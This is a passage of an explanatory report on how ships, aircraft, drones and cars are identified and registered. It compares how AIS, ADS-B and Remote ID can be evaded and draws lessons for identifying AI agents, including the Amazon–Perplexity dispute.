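# Identity and registration for AI agents: what ship and aircraft identification shows about evasion

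## What an identity scheme consists of

An identity scheme lets people tell one ship, aircraft, car or computer program from another and find out who is responsible for it. Ships and aircraft have had such schemes for a long time. Each carries an identifier and appears in a register, and most large ones also broadcast their identity by radio. Some operators switch the broadcast off, falsify it, or sail under a registration that does not exist. Researchers, standards bodies and companies now want something similar for AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions, such as buying goods or sending messages, with limited human supervision. Because schemes for agents are new, they have far less history of abuse to learn from than those for ships and aircraft.

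A car's number plate is a humbler case than either, and it already has every part that the larger schemes have.

### The five parts of a number plate scheme

The string of letters and digits on a British number plate is the identifier, which refers to one particular car. The register is the official list that links the identifier to facts about the car and to a responsible person, the registered keeper. The Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA) is the registrar, the body that maintains the register, admits entries and can suspend or remove them. The plates at each end of the car are the display, which shows the identifier to other people.

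A police officer, a car-park operator or a roadside camera system then compares the plate with the register. Whoever decides how to act on the result is the relying party. The last part of the scheme is the consequence when the check fails. Drivers who display a plate incorrectly risk a fine of up to £1,000, according to the Department for Transport's September 2026 press release, *Crackdown on illegal number plates with new government funded roads policing team*.

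Different organisations are responsible for these parts. The DVLA runs the register, but private suppliers make the plates. There were 34,455 suppliers registered with the DVLA when a group of British parliamentarians looked into the trade, according to RAC's *Parliamentary group uncovers widespread number plate illegality, putting national security at risk*. In a written answer published by UK Parliament (2026), the government said that officials were considering tighter checks on suppliers, and that enforcement on the road was a matter for the police. A scheme can therefore fail even when the registrar is careful, if the people who make the plates are careless or the people who read them are busy.

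### Identification, authentication, authorisation and attribution

People use the word "identity" for four different things, and most confusion about identity schemes comes from mixing them up. Identification means working out which particular thing is involved, as when a camera captures a car's number plate and software finds the matching registration entry. Authentication means proving that the claimed identity is true, in this example that the car carrying the plate is the car in the entry. Authorisation means deciding what the holder may do. Attribution means establishing who answers for an act.

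The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines most of these terms, with online accounts in mind, in the *Glossary* of its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Proud-Madruga and colleagues, 2025). It describes an identifier as a data object associated with a single entity in a given context and never with any other. British number plates don't quite meet this definition, because an owner can move a registration from one car to another, whereas the number stamped on the chassis stays with the car. Authenticating means proving possession and control of something tied to the account, such as a password or a cryptographic device, and authorising means deciding to grant access. The glossary has no entry for attribution, and the guidelines assume that the subject, whose identity is in question, is a human being. Both gaps cause difficulty when the subject is software acting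 for somebody else.

With the number plate it is easy to see each step succeed while the next one fails.

A cloned plate carries the registration of a legitimate car but is fitted to another. The camera gets a clear image and the register has a genuine entry for the plate, but that entry is for a different car, so the speeding notice goes to that car's innocent keeper. Motorists reported 11,394 such cases to the DVLA in 2025, up from 10,463 the year before and 7,377 in 2020, according to Bodyshop Magazine's *Number plate cloning spikes by nine per cent* (2026). The true figure could well be higher, since a driver has to notice the clone before reporting it.

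Now suppose the plate is on the right car. The driver takes it into a clean air zone, where the most polluting vehicles must pay a charge, and does not pay. The identification is correct and the car matches its register entry, but it had no permission to be there without paying. The authorities can find this out because the plate is the car's own.

A camera might photograph a car that is taxed, insured and allowed on the road travelling at twice the speed limit. The register gives the name of the car's keeper, who may be a hire company, a parent or an employer, but not the name of the driver. No improvement in the plate or the camera would close this gap, so British law requires the keeper to say who was driving.

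The cloning figures point to the scheme's most obvious weakness, which is that nothing on a number plate proves it belongs to the car carrying it. The weakness is tolerable because most drivers are honest, cars are bulky, and a photograph of the plate also shows the car's make and colour, which an officer can compare with the register.

### Digital signatures and certificates

A digital signature supplies the proof that a plate lacks. The holder has two linked keys, which are long strings of data. The holder keeps the private key secret, and anyone may have the public key. Software uses the private key to produce a signature for one particular message. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature came from the matching private key and that nobody has altered the message since. The signature can't be moved to a different message the way a plate can be moved to a different car.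 To show whose public key it is, a certificate authority, an organisation that relying parties already trust, signs a short document called a public-key certificate, which ties an identifier to the key. Web browsers check one whenever they open a site whose address begins with "https". The wider term credential covers any digitally signed statement that a relying party can check about an agent or about its principal, the person or company the agent acts for.

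A valid signature shows only that someone with access to the private key signed the message. The signature is still valid if the owner lent the key or a thief copied it. NIST notes that signatures alone do not protect against replay, in which an attacker captures a genuine message and sends it again. A certificate is a statement by the authority that issued it, and is only as reliable as that authority's checks. A browser's padlock, for example, shows that the site really is at the address displayed, but not whether a shop there will deliver the goods.

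### Cooperative identification and independent observation

A car's license plate is a form of cooperative identification, in which the object being identified reports its own identity. This depends on the operator's willingness to take part and on the object's equipment working, while independent observation requires neither.

Aviation has the clearest terms for the difference. Primary radar sends out a radio wave and detects its reflection, using the delay to find the aircraft's distance and the antenna's direction to find its bearing. The US Federal Aviation Administration's page *Radar Surveillance Terminology* classes this as non-cooperative because the aircraft doesn't have to do anything. Secondary radar is cooperative because it relies on a transponder, a radio on board the aircraft, to answer its signal with the aircraft's identification and altitude.

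SKYbrary's *Surveillance*, an article in an aviation safety reference, distinguishes between systems by where the aircraft's position is calculated. With secondary radar, the aircraft supplies its identity, but the ground station measures its position. With ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast), the aircraft calculates its own position, usually from satellites, and broadcasts it along with its identity, so the controller has to trust the aircraft for both. The Automatic Identification System (AIS) that ships carry likewise broadcasts what the ship reports about itself.

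Identity schemes give up independent measurement mostly because cooperation provides much more information. Primary radar shows an aircraft as an unnamed dot, while a transponder gives the controller its name, its height and sometimes the pilot's intentions. ADS-B also typically updates about every second, compared with about every ten seconds for en-route radar. The drawback is that controllers can lose track of an aircraft when cooperation stops. Some countries have no primary radar, and there, according to SKYbrary, an aircraft whose transponder fails disappears from the controller's screen.

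A roadside camera falls somewhere between the two kinds. It needs the plate to identify a car, but it still records a car without one, which shows that something is hiding, though not what. The most useful evidence tends to be a mismatch between the two kinds of information, either a dot with no broadcast or the reverse.

### An everyday case: the shopping agent

In the NIST draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) describe agents as systems capable of "autonomous decision-making and taking action with limited human supervision". They ask how organisations can identify, authenticate and authorise such systems, and how to tie an agent's actions back to a human who approved them.

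A customer might tell an assistant in a web browser to find a particular brand of coffee on Amazon and buy it. Amazon then receives requests from the customer's own account, after a correct login. It would like to know whether a person or a program is making them, which company's program it is, and whether the customer asked for the purchase, but it can't tell any of this from the login.

The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI search company, concerned an assistant of this kind in Perplexity's Comet browser. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), Amazon's terms of service require AI agents to identify themselves and stay within the public parts of the site. Amazon alleged that it could not tell Comet's activity from a human customer's. A program can state its name to a website in a line of text called a user-agent string, but Perplexity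 had declined to send one that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Like a number plate, a user-agent string claims an identity without proving it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal for agent identifiers, notes that any attacker could mimic a system's name in a request.

Attribution is another part of an identity scheme. Amazon argued that the assistant's actions were Perplexity's, because Perplexity's servers sent it instructions for navigating the shop. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed in August 2026. The main US anti-hacking statute punishes "whoever" gains access without authorisation, and the court read that word to mean a person. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the court reasoned that the assistant was a tool and that the user accessed Amazon, because the user's browser contacted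 Amazon's servers and Perplexity's servers never did. The court let the ruling stand in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The ruling is narrow. The judges found "little to no existing caselaw" on who is responsible for an agent, as the law firm ZwillGen notes, and left open whether a product built differently would get a different answer. Amazon can also still enforce its terms as a contract.

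On 20 September Amazon began blocking Muse, an assistant from Meta, and told reporters that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods". *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports both positions, along with a further complaint from Amazon that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shop. A relying party may want to know whose agent is calling for safety reasons, but also so that it can turn away a competitor. The block suggests that Amazon had some way of recognising Muse even though, by Amazon's account, Muse did not identify itself.

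Banks face the same problem with more at stake. They have detected personal AI agents working in customers' accounts, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*. Several large US banks responded in October 2026 by refusing to let outside agents move money. Bank of America said it is limiting agents until it has established who is liable for a payment that an AI authorised. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) also mentions lenders' worry that agents would move customers' idle deposits to accounts that pay better.

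A shop or bank that cannot tell one outside agent from another can only admit them all or shut them all out. The project that Booth and colleagues propose would not help at first, because it deals with agents inside an organisation and leaves external agents from untrusted sources for later.

### Three ways to fail

The ways of defeating an identity scheme sort into three, and the same three turn up on roads, at sea and in the air.

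One way identification can fail is that there is no readable signal. A car may have no plate, or one that cameras cannot read. A ship may "go dark" by ceasing to broadcast, lawfully or not, and an agent may visit a website without giving a name. The remedy is independent observation. British police, for example, are trialling goggles that can pick out plates criminals have made unreadable to cameras.

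Another is a false signal, as with the cloned plate. At sea and in the air this is called spoofing, which covers false positions as well as false names. Observation helps if it contradicts the signal, and a digital signature makes it much harder to use another party's identity.

The hardest evasion to catch is a true signal backed by a false registration. If a buyer registers a car in the name of someone who does not exist, the DVLA still issues a real plate, and the plate is on the right car and matches the database. Every check that a relying party can make at the roadside succeeds, but the fine never reaches the buyer. Chan and colleagues separate verifiability from accuracy in AI systems. A relying party can confirm who wrote an agent's ID and that nobody tampered with it, and the information inside can still be wrong. They had honest mistakes in mind, such as a deployer (the company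 that runs the system for its users) linking to out-of-date documentation, but a fraudulent entry would pass the same checks. Somebody has to examine the register to catch it, because better cameras and stronger cryptography can't detect information that was already false when it was registered.

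## How ships are identified and registered

A merchant ship has three identities, and a different body issues each. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, runs a scheme that gives each hull a number, which it keeps until the ship is scrapped. A country enters the ship in its national register, which gives the ship a nationality and makes that country the flag state, whose law governs it. The flag state's radio authority assigns a nine-digit number for the ship's radio equipment. If the owner moves the ship to another flag, the radio number changes too, but the IMO number does not. The ship's name is the least reliable identifier because owners change it freely.

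### The IMO number

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) introduced its ship identification number in 1987. According to IMO's history of the scheme, the number became compulsory in 1996 under the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), the main treaty on merchant ship safety. The rule covers passenger ships of at least 100 gross tonnage, a measure of internal volume, and cargo ships of at least 300. Warships and pleasure yachts are exempt.

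The data company S&P Global allocates IMO numbers free of charge. Under the rules that IMO (2025) adopted in December 2025, a shipyard, owner or operator may apply for one, normally when the ship is built or first joins a register. The number goes on the ship's certificates. SOLAS also requires it to be permanently marked in plain view on the hull or superstructure, and passenger ships must have it where it can be read from the air. One ship built in Japan has kept the same number through eight names and five flags.

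S&P Global never gives a ship's deleted IMO number to another ship, according to IMO's *Implementation of resolution A.1215(34)* (2026). The circular also states that having a number "does not define the status of the ship", which depends on the certificates that the flag state issues, so a ship can have a valid number without the right to sail.

Anyone can look up a number in IMO's online database. S&P Global lists a ship's status as "unknown" if it has no information about the ship's flag, or if two or more countries have the ship on their registers. Every 30 June, S&P Global sends each flag state a list of the ships recorded under its flag. The flag state must report any changes, and IMO then treats the data as verified. The check therefore depends on how carefully the flag state's officials review the list. If they report that a ship is not theirs, the database marks it as having a "false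 flag", according to IMO's *Legal Committee work on fraudulent registration of ships*.

### What the last digit checks

The seventh digit of an IMO number is a check digit, which people can calculate from the other six. The tanker Smyrtos, which British marines boarded in the English Channel in June 2026, has the number 9389100, according to The Maritime Executive's *Britain Seizes its First Shadow Fleet Tanker* (2026). To check it, multiply the first six digits by 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 in turn and add the results:

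9×7 + 3×6 + 8×5 + 9×4 + 1×3 + 0×2 = 63 + 18 + 40 + 36 + 3 + 0 = 160

The total ends in 0, and so does the IMO number, so the number passes.

If a port clerk swaps the 8 and the 9 in 9389100 and types 9398100, the total becomes 161. The last digit should then be 1, not 0, so the clerk's software can reject the entry. The check catches every swap of two different neighbouring digits among the first six, because the swap changes the total by one to nine and so always changes its last digit. Some misread digits go undetected, since different numbers can produce totals with the same last digit.

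The check digit calculation uses only the digits of the number, so 9389100 passes whether it is on the Smyrtos or another tanker. A valid check digit is therefore not evidence about the ship. Unlike a digital signature, it involves no secret, so anyone can calculate one by hand.

### Flags and the genuine link

A port or navy can tell from a ship's flag whose law governs the ship and which government to ask about it. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, each country sets its own conditions for registration, and a ship may sail under only one flag. The flag state must exercise effective control over the ship in "administrative, technical and social matters", including its seaworthiness and the training of its crew. Other countries have only limited grounds for boarding the ship on the high seas, so they rely heavily on the flag state to exercise this control.

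Countries differ in whose ships they register. IMO's *Registration of ships and fraudulent registration matters* distinguishes closed registers, which admit only ships with ties to the country through ownership or crewing, from open registers, which also admit ships that foreigners own or control. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands have large open registers. Critics call these flags of convenience, because an owner can choose a country for its low taxes or lenient rules without doing business there. The term "open" refers only to who may apply, however, and some open registers supervise their ships well. An open register with a large fleet can afford surveyors and lawyers that a small closed one can't.

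Article 91 of the Law of the Sea convention appears to limit the practice by requiring "a genuine link between the State and the ship", but it does not define the link. On an economic reading, some of the owners, managers or crew should come from the flag state. On a supervisory reading, the flag state need only actually control the ship after registering it. Governments tried to settle the matter in 1986 with a UN convention on ship registration, which set standards for ownership, management and accountability, but it has never entered into force.

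The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea leaned toward the supervisory reading in 1999, in a case about the tanker Saiga. It held that the genuine link is meant to make flag states carry out their duties, and that other countries cannot use its absence to challenge the validity of a registration. A port official who doubts that a ship has any real connection with its flag therefore can't treat the registration as void for that reason. IMO acknowledges that no binding international framework governs the registration process, so the official also can't assume that two registrars made the same checks.

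### The owner behind a correct entry

Even a careful registrar may not know who ultimately controls a ship. IMO's scheme gives permanent numbers to ships, shipping companies and registered owners. The company and owner numbers have been compulsory since 2009 for ships under the relevant part of SOLAS. But IMO defines the registered owner as the owner named on the certificate of registry, often a company. The certificate need not name the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately controls that company or takes its profits.

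A tanker might belong to a company that has no other assets and may be little more than a postal address. A second company, in a country that keeps shareholders' names private, might hold all of the first company's shares. The register entry is still correct, because the first company does own the tanker. An inspector can confirm that the number on the hull, the certificate and the owner's number all agree, and still not know who chose the cargo or who could pay for an oil spill. Car registration has a similar gap, since it identifies a car's keeper but not its driver.

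Respectable owners often put each ship in its own company so that a claim against one ship does not endanger the rest of the fleet. Lenders are used to this arrangement and much of the industry uses it, so it does not by itself give a registrar reason to suspect wrongdoing.

In April 2026 IMO's Legal Committee approved guidelines on what a registrar should find out. Flag states should "obtain and verify, as applicable" a company's incorporation documents, its registers of directors and shareholders, people's passports, or beneficial ownership information, according to IMO. The words "as applicable" and "or" give registrars considerable discretion, and seem to let them stop at the first company if its papers are in order. The guidelines are also non-binding, according to the shipowners' association BIMCO (*IMO LEG 114*, 2026).

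### The radio number

The nine-digit radio number is the Maritime Mobile Service Identity, or MMSI. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio use, sets the format, and national authorities assign the numbers. In the United States the Federal Communications Commission manages them, according to the US Coast Guard. Coast Guard rescue staff use the numbers to identify vessels in distress.

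The first three digits of a ship's MMSI identify the country with jurisdiction over the ship. Under ITU's *Assignment and use of identities in the maritime mobile service* (2026), the new administration should therefore replace the MMSI and notify the ITU as soon as possible when a ship changes flag. If a ship claims one country's flag but its MMSI begins with another's digits, either it has changed flag recently or its owner should explain the mismatch.

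An MMSI has nine digits, and the first few are fixed by country. Each country therefore has a limited supply, so the ITU allows reuse. A number can go to another ship once it has been missing from two successive editions of the ITU's published list, or for two years, whichever is longer. An MMSI in an old record may now belong to a different ship, and one ship may have had several MMSIs. Anyone tracing a ship over ten years needs the IMO number to link its records.

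### How AIS works

AIS broadcasts these identifiers by radio, along with the ship's position. SOLAS chapter V, regulation 19, requires it on all ships of at least 300 gross tonnage on international voyages, on cargo ships of at least 500 gross tonnage that stay in domestic waters, and on passenger ships of any size. These ships had to carry it by the end of 2004, according to IMO's *AIS transponders*. Most yachts and fishing boats are too small for the rule, though national law may cover them. A flag state can also exempt certain ships. Crews must keep AIS on at all times, apart from some lawful exceptions that protect navigational information.

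An AIS set combines readings from the ship's instruments with information that people type in. The table follows IMO's *Performance Standards for a Universal Shipborne Automatic Identification System (AIS)* (2024).

| Information | Source | How often the set sends it |
|---|---|---|
| MMSI | Entered when the set is installed | With every message |
| IMO number, name, call sign, dimensions, type of ship | Mostly entered when the set is installed | Every 6 minutes |
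| Position, time, course, speed, heading, rate of turn | Sensors | Every 2 to 12 seconds under way, every 3 minutes at anchor |
| Navigational status, such as "at anchor" | Crew, by hand | With the position |
| Draught, hazardous cargo, destination, arrival time | Crew, mostly by hand | Every 6 minutes |

The interval between transmissions depends on how quickly the information goes out of date. A ship doing 10 knots on a steady course reports its position every 12 seconds, and one doing 25 knots while turning reports every 2 seconds. A ship sends its permanent IMO number only every six minutes, so a receiver may log dozens of positions under the MMSI alone before it gets the IMO number.

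The fields that crews fill in are inconsistent even when nobody is trying to deceive. EU governments and several shipping bodies reported in IMO's *Revision of the Revised guidelines for the onboard operational use* (2026) that only 37 per cent of 2,115 ships arriving at Rotterdam gave the port's standard code as their destination. The rest used more than 30 other versions. Most ships also did not state the units for their draught, and nobody could be sure which time zone any arrival time was in. The governments and shipping bodies want AIS sets to offer a list of standard entries, which IMO would approve in 2030 under their timetable. Until then, an odd destination may only reflect haste, so it is weak evidence of deception.

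Other ships, aircraft, coastal authorities and anyone ashore with a suitable receiver can pick up the broadcasts. The signals travel roughly in straight lines, so a coastal station receives them only from ships within a few tens of miles. Satellites extend the coverage to the open ocean, but in busy waters a satellite receives messages from so many ships at once that they overlap and some are lost. Private companies collect the signals from coastal stations and satellites and sell the combined record or put it on public maps.

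In December 2004, the month of the final deadline for fitting AIS, IMO's safety committee condemned the publication of AIS data on the web as a danger to ships and ports, and urged governments to discourage it. Public maps of the data appeared anyway, and journalists, insurers and sanctions investigators now depend on them.

Analysts who use AIS messages to study what ships did in the past are relying on the system for something it was not designed to do. IMO's standards list collision avoidance first among its functions, followed by informing coastal states about ships and cargoes and helping to manage traffic. An open broadcast works well for avoiding collisions because an officer on the bridge wants to know at once about any ship nearby, whoever made its equipment, and can check the report against the radar and the view from the window. An analyst reading the same message a month later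 cannot make those checks.

The Automatic Identification System (AIS) does not authenticate the sender. Receivers check messages for transmission errors, but the standards do not require a signature confirming which ship sent them. False AIS data can therefore look identical to genuine data.

The 2024 revision responds to the shadow fleet, the often old tankers with hidden owners that carry sanctioned oil. New sets should detect attempts to disable them and prevent unauthorised changes to their data, and only a manufacturer's authorised agent should be able to alter the IMO number. Each set should also broadcast an equipment number that matches a marking on its case, so an inspector on board can compare the two. These measures make a set harder to tamper with, but they don't let a distant receiver verify that a message came from the ship it names. They apply only to equipment installed from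 2029, and ships may keep using older sets.

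## How aircraft and drones are identified and registered

An aircraft takes the nationality of the country that registers it, as a ship does. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on civil aviation, only one country can validly register an aircraft at a time. The registration mark on the outside of the aircraft identifies the country first and then the individual aircraft. Marks begin with N in the United States, G in Britain and D in Germany. When an owner moves an aircraft to another country's register, the new registrar issues a mark to replace the old one. Only the manufacturer's serial number stays the same. It serves roughly the same purpose as a ship's IMO number, except that each manufacturer numbers its own aircraft.

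The national register links the mark to the aircraft's type, serial number and owner. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs the US register, which anyone can search online, although private owners can ask the agency to withhold their personal details. As with ships, the registered owner may be a company or a trust rather than the person in control. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), has urged the FAA to do more to prevent and detect fraud in aircraft registration.

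### The 24-bit address

An aircraft's transponder has its own identifier, a 24-bit address. There are 2^24 = 16,777,216 possible addresses. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, allots them to countries in blocks, and each country's registrar gives one to each aircraft.

All the addresses in a block begin with the same bits, and the length of this prefix determines the size of the block. The US prefix is 4 bits long, which leaves 20 bits for individual aircraft, or 2^20 = 1,048,576 addresses. The smallest blocks have a 14-bit prefix and contain 2^10 = 1,024 addresses. As with a ship's MMSI, the prefix shows the country of registration, and an aircraft gets a new address when its registration moves to another country.

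### What a controller sees

When an airliner approaches a busy airport, primary radar shows the controller only an unidentified echo, which could also come from a flock of birds.

Secondary radar sends out a signal, and the airliner's transponder replies with its altitude and a four-digit code that a controller has given the crew. Each digit runs from 0 to 7, so there are only 8^4 = 4,096 codes and controllers have to reuse them. The code identifies a flight only after a computer matches it with a flight plan and puts the flight's call sign on the screen. Newer transponders, known as Mode S, also send the aircraft's 24-bit address, so the radar can contact one aircraft at a time.

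The airliner also automatically broadcasts its address, call sign, altitude, speed and satellite-derived position by ADS-B. The controller's system usually combines these reports with the radar data in a single labelled symbol, so the controller may not notice which parts the radar measured and which the aircraft reported.

The call sign on the label identifies the flight rather than the aircraft. An airline may use the same call sign every morning with a different aircraft, and crews commonly enter it by hand. The 24-bit address is a better starting point for an investigator who wants to know which aircraft flew.

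### Who must carry ADS-B

The US mandate for ADS-B depends mainly on where an aircraft flies, while the European Union's depends on the aircraft itself. Since January 2020, section 91.225 of the US federal aviation regulations has required ADS-B around major airports and in most airspace at or above 10,000 feet. The EU mandate took effect in December 2020 and is now part of Implementing Regulation 2023/1770. It covers aircraft that fly under instrument rules and either weigh more than 5,700 kilograms at take-off or can cruise faster than 250 knots, with exemptions for some older ones. Both sets of rules treat military flights separately. An airliner therefore needs ADS-B on both continents, but a light aircraft that stays low and away from cities may not need it on either.

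ADS-B messages are neither encrypted nor authenticated. Anyone with a suitable receiver can read them, which is how flight-tracking websites work, but nothing in a message proves that it came from the aircraft it names. The openness was deliberate, because an aircraft has to be visible to every other aircraft nearby and to controllers in every country it crosses, without any prior arrangement. When the FAA issued its ADS-B mandate in 2010, it rejected encryption, saying it would limit the system's use internationally.

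That argument explains the lack of encryption better than the lack of authentication, because anyone can still read a signed message. The obstacles to signing are more practical. A typical digital signature is several times longer than an entire ADS-B message, and the radio frequency is already crowded. Somebody would also have to issue keys to aircraft worldwide and cancel any stolen keys.

### Remote ID for drones

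Drones are the nearest precedent for registering AI agents, since they are cheap and numerous and many of their owners know little about aviation law. US owners must generally register a drone with the FAA, unless it weighs 0.55 pounds (about 250 grams) or less and they fly it only for recreation. They also mark the registration number on it, but nobody on the ground can read a number on a small drone 300 feet up. The FAA therefore requires a radio broadcast called Remote ID, which it calls a "digital license plate".

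The FAA could not simply have put drones on ADS-B. Hundreds of thousands of extra transmitters might have overloaded the frequency airliners use, and giving each registered drone its own address would have taken up most of the US block. FAA's *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) created Remote ID and bars most drones from using ADS-B. The rule is now Part 89 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

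An owner can comply by buying a drone with built-in Remote ID, known as standard Remote ID, or by attaching a small transmitter called a broadcast module. An owner can also fly without either in an area the FAA has approved for this, such as a model-aircraft club's field.

At least once a second, a standard Remote ID drone broadcasts its serial number, position, altitude and velocity, the position and altitude of the control station, the time, and whether there is an emergency. A broadcast module sends its own serial number and gives the take-off point instead of the control station's position, so an officer who follows its signal to find the pilot may find that the pilot has moved. The owner can also move a module from one drone to another, so it is better evidence of who is flying than of which drone is in the air, according to ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis*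 (2025), a study by a university research alliance for the FAA.

Anyone nearby with a compatible phone can receive the broadcast and may learn exactly where the pilot is standing, but not the pilot's name. Only the FAA, and police or security officials it authorises, can match the serial number to an owner, because the FAA keeps the drone register private. Its register of larger aircraft is public, so a bystander can often find out who owns an airliner overhead.

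The FAA originally proposed that drones should also report over the internet to a central service, but dropped the idea after public objections and technical difficulties. It argued that a local broadcast was cheaper, worked without an internet connection and was less vulnerable to widespread failure. However, a broadcast leaves no record unless a receiver is nearby, and the United States had no consolidated network of receivers. Pierce Aerospace, which supplied the receivers for the ASSURE study, put their range at about 3 nautical miles in built-up areas and 7 in the countryside.

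Remote ID has the same weakness as ADS-B and AIS, because US rules do not require drones to authenticate their messages. The industry standard includes an optional authentication method, according to *TBRD* (2025), which proposes a way to use it.

### Police use, from 2024 to 2026

Before Remote ID, finding a drone's pilot depended largely on luck. Los Angeles International Airport recorded 205 reports of nearby drones over a few years from April 2016 but identified and contacted the operator in only one case, according to Defense Daily.

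The broadcast was supposed to change this, but GAO's *Drones* (2024) found that the state and local police forces it contacted knew little about Remote ID or how to use it. An officer who picked up a serial number had to send it to one of the FAA's 25 law enforcement agents nationwide, who also worked on drug smuggling by air and typically replied within 48 hours. Most of the drone flights in the ASSURE study lasted less than 35 minutes. The name could arrive two days after the drone had landed, soon enough to issue a fine but too late to help an officer end a flight near a runway.

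The FAA has since built a lookup tool called DiSCVR. Authorised users enter a serial number, a registration number or a location, and the tool returns any matching registration or flight permission. According to Autonomy Global's *DiSCVR*, the Transportation Security Administration, which protects airports, had run roughly 10,000 queries by March 2026 and reported that such work now took minutes to hours.

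Most police officers still can't use the tool themselves. According to the FAA, they go through one of its agents or a partner of the Department of Homeland Security, and a force that wants direct access needs the department's sponsorship and approval. The Justice Department, which includes the FBI, chose not to take part. GAO now counts two of its four recommendations as carried out, on teaching police about Remote ID and planning the lookup tool. The other two, on a Homeland Security app and live drone data over a network, are still open. Homeland Security had expected to finish the app by August 2025. In May 2026 the FAA told GAO that a forthcoming rule on flights beyond the pilot's line of sight would deal with the network.

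Police were also unsure how far they could lawfully use drone-detection equipment, because federal law restricts the interception of communications. A Justice Department opinion of 24 November 2026 cleared a range of detection tools with a few exceptions, according to Wilkinson (2026), *DOJ greenlights drone-detection tactics for law enforcement*. Cuarto Poder's *Avala EE. UU. tecnologías para detectar drones* reports that receiving Remote ID is generally lawful because the broadcasts are meant for the public, while intercepting other drone signals needs case-by-case assessment. The opinion came more than two and a half years after the FAA began enforcing the broadcast rule.

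Even a quick lookup has limited value as evidence. Justice Department officials told GAO that Remote ID might help the FBI separate registered drones from unregistered ones that might be flying for a criminal purpose. The FAA is more cautious and describes the main benefit as ruling drones out of an investigation. It warns that a missing record doesn't necessarily mean the flight is unlawful, since some drones need no registration. A missing record is therefore only a reason to look further.

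### How many owners comply

The FAA made compliance compulsory in September 2023 and then put off enforcement until March 2024, because broadcast modules were scarce and it had not worked through the applications for approved flying areas. A year after enforcement began, many registrations still listed no Remote ID equipment. ASSURE gives the FAA's figures for April 2025:

| Type of registration | Total | With Remote ID | Share |
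|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial and other non-recreational | 415,095 | 207,665 | 50.0% |
| Recreational | 456,169 | 139,166 | 30.5% |

Together that is about 40 per cent. The true rate of compliance could be higher, because some of the remaining owners may fly only in approved areas or not at all, or lower, because a drone with the equipment on record may not be broadcasting. The figures exclude owners who never registered.

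The serial number a drone broadcasts may also differ from the one in the register. In December 2025 the aviation law firm Rupprecht Law examined 7,459 drones from four manufacturers in the register that airliners also use. In 4,630 cases the serial number did not fit the series that the FAA had accepted for the manufacturer's built-in Remote ID, and only 18 of those entries had a broadcast module's number instead. The firm suspects that most of these owners are unaware of the rule and enter the number on the airframe. It chose the four manufacturers it deals with most, so the result is weak evidence about drones in general. But an honest owner who buys a module and leaves the airframe's number in the register can defeat the scheme by accident, because a police search for the module's number will find nothing.

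Penalties have been slow as well. In April 2026, partly to prepare for that summer's football World Cup, the FAA (2026) announced a programme that offers first-time offenders a reduced penalty for less serious violations if they admit liability and give up their right to appeal. By 20 June, nine days into the tournament, federal agencies had recorded more than 600 drone incursions into restricted airspace around the US venues, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule* (2026). Not all such pilots mean harm. Skores (2026) reported in *Drone seizures and arrests for flying too close to World Cup events* that one man facing charges was trying to film a church in Houston.

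Remote ID can help police find a pilot like that, but it can't keep the drone out. In July a federal rule set out how state and local police could use new powers to bring drones down.

### Ships, airliners and drones compared

The differences between the three largely explain why registration works better for some than for others. The figures for ships and airliners are approximate.

| | Merchant ships | Airliners | Small drones |
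|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 110,000 worldwide | 30,000 worldwide | 870,000 registrations in the US alone |
| Price when new | Often tens of millions of dollars, over $100 million for a large tanker | Tens to hundreds of millions of dollars | Mostly hundreds to a few thousand dollars |
| Inspection | Regular surveys, plus checks in port | Airworthiness certificate and scheduled maintenance | Usually none |
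| Replacement | Months second-hand, years for a new one | Months second-hand, years for a new one | Often the same day |

Confiscation is a far smaller loss for the owner of a drone, who can buy another the same day, than for the owner of an airliner. Price also affects how often anyone checks the identifier. Inspectors can compare ships and airliners with their papers when ships call at ports and airliners go in for maintenance, but a $500 drone isn't worth a morning of an inspector's time.

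The best place to check a drone is probably the factory. About four in five of the commercial registrations with Remote ID have it built in, so those owners didn't have to attach it themselves. One Chinese manufacturer, DJI, accounts for more than 96 per cent of US drone operations, according to Unmanned Airspace's *DJI drones account for more than 96% of US operations*. That figure comes from Remote ID data, which leave out drones that don't broadcast, so DJI's real share may be different. Even so, the FAA can reach most of the drones it knows about through a few companies, which is far easier than persuading several hundred thousand owners one at a time.

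## Switching the signal off

When a ship or aircraft stops broadcasting, anyone tracking it remotely sees only a gap. A tanker might report from one coast, then no messages arrive for two days, and then it reports from another coast. The record shows how long the gap lasted but not why it happened.

### Four causes of a gap

The ship may have sent its signal without anyone receiving it. Satellites miss some messages in busy waters, and a ship can drop out of the record when it sails out of range of receivers on the coast into an area that satellites cover poorly.

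Equipment also fails. The set may be broken or badly configured, and since it mainly serves other people, the crew may not notice.

A ship's master may lawfully switch AIS off where broadcasting would put the ship in danger, for example in waters where pirates operate. Some fishing vessels are exempt because their fishing grounds are confidential, and military aircraft have their own exemptions.

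The remaining cause is concealment, as when a crew wants to fish in another country's waters or load sanctioned oil unobserved.

These causes can overlap. A captain who switches off the signal to avoid pirates may also be hiding a meeting with another ship. Investigators usually have to rule out causes one at a time, and poor reception is the easiest to rule out because it also affects nearby ships.

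### Separating deliberate gaps from poor reception

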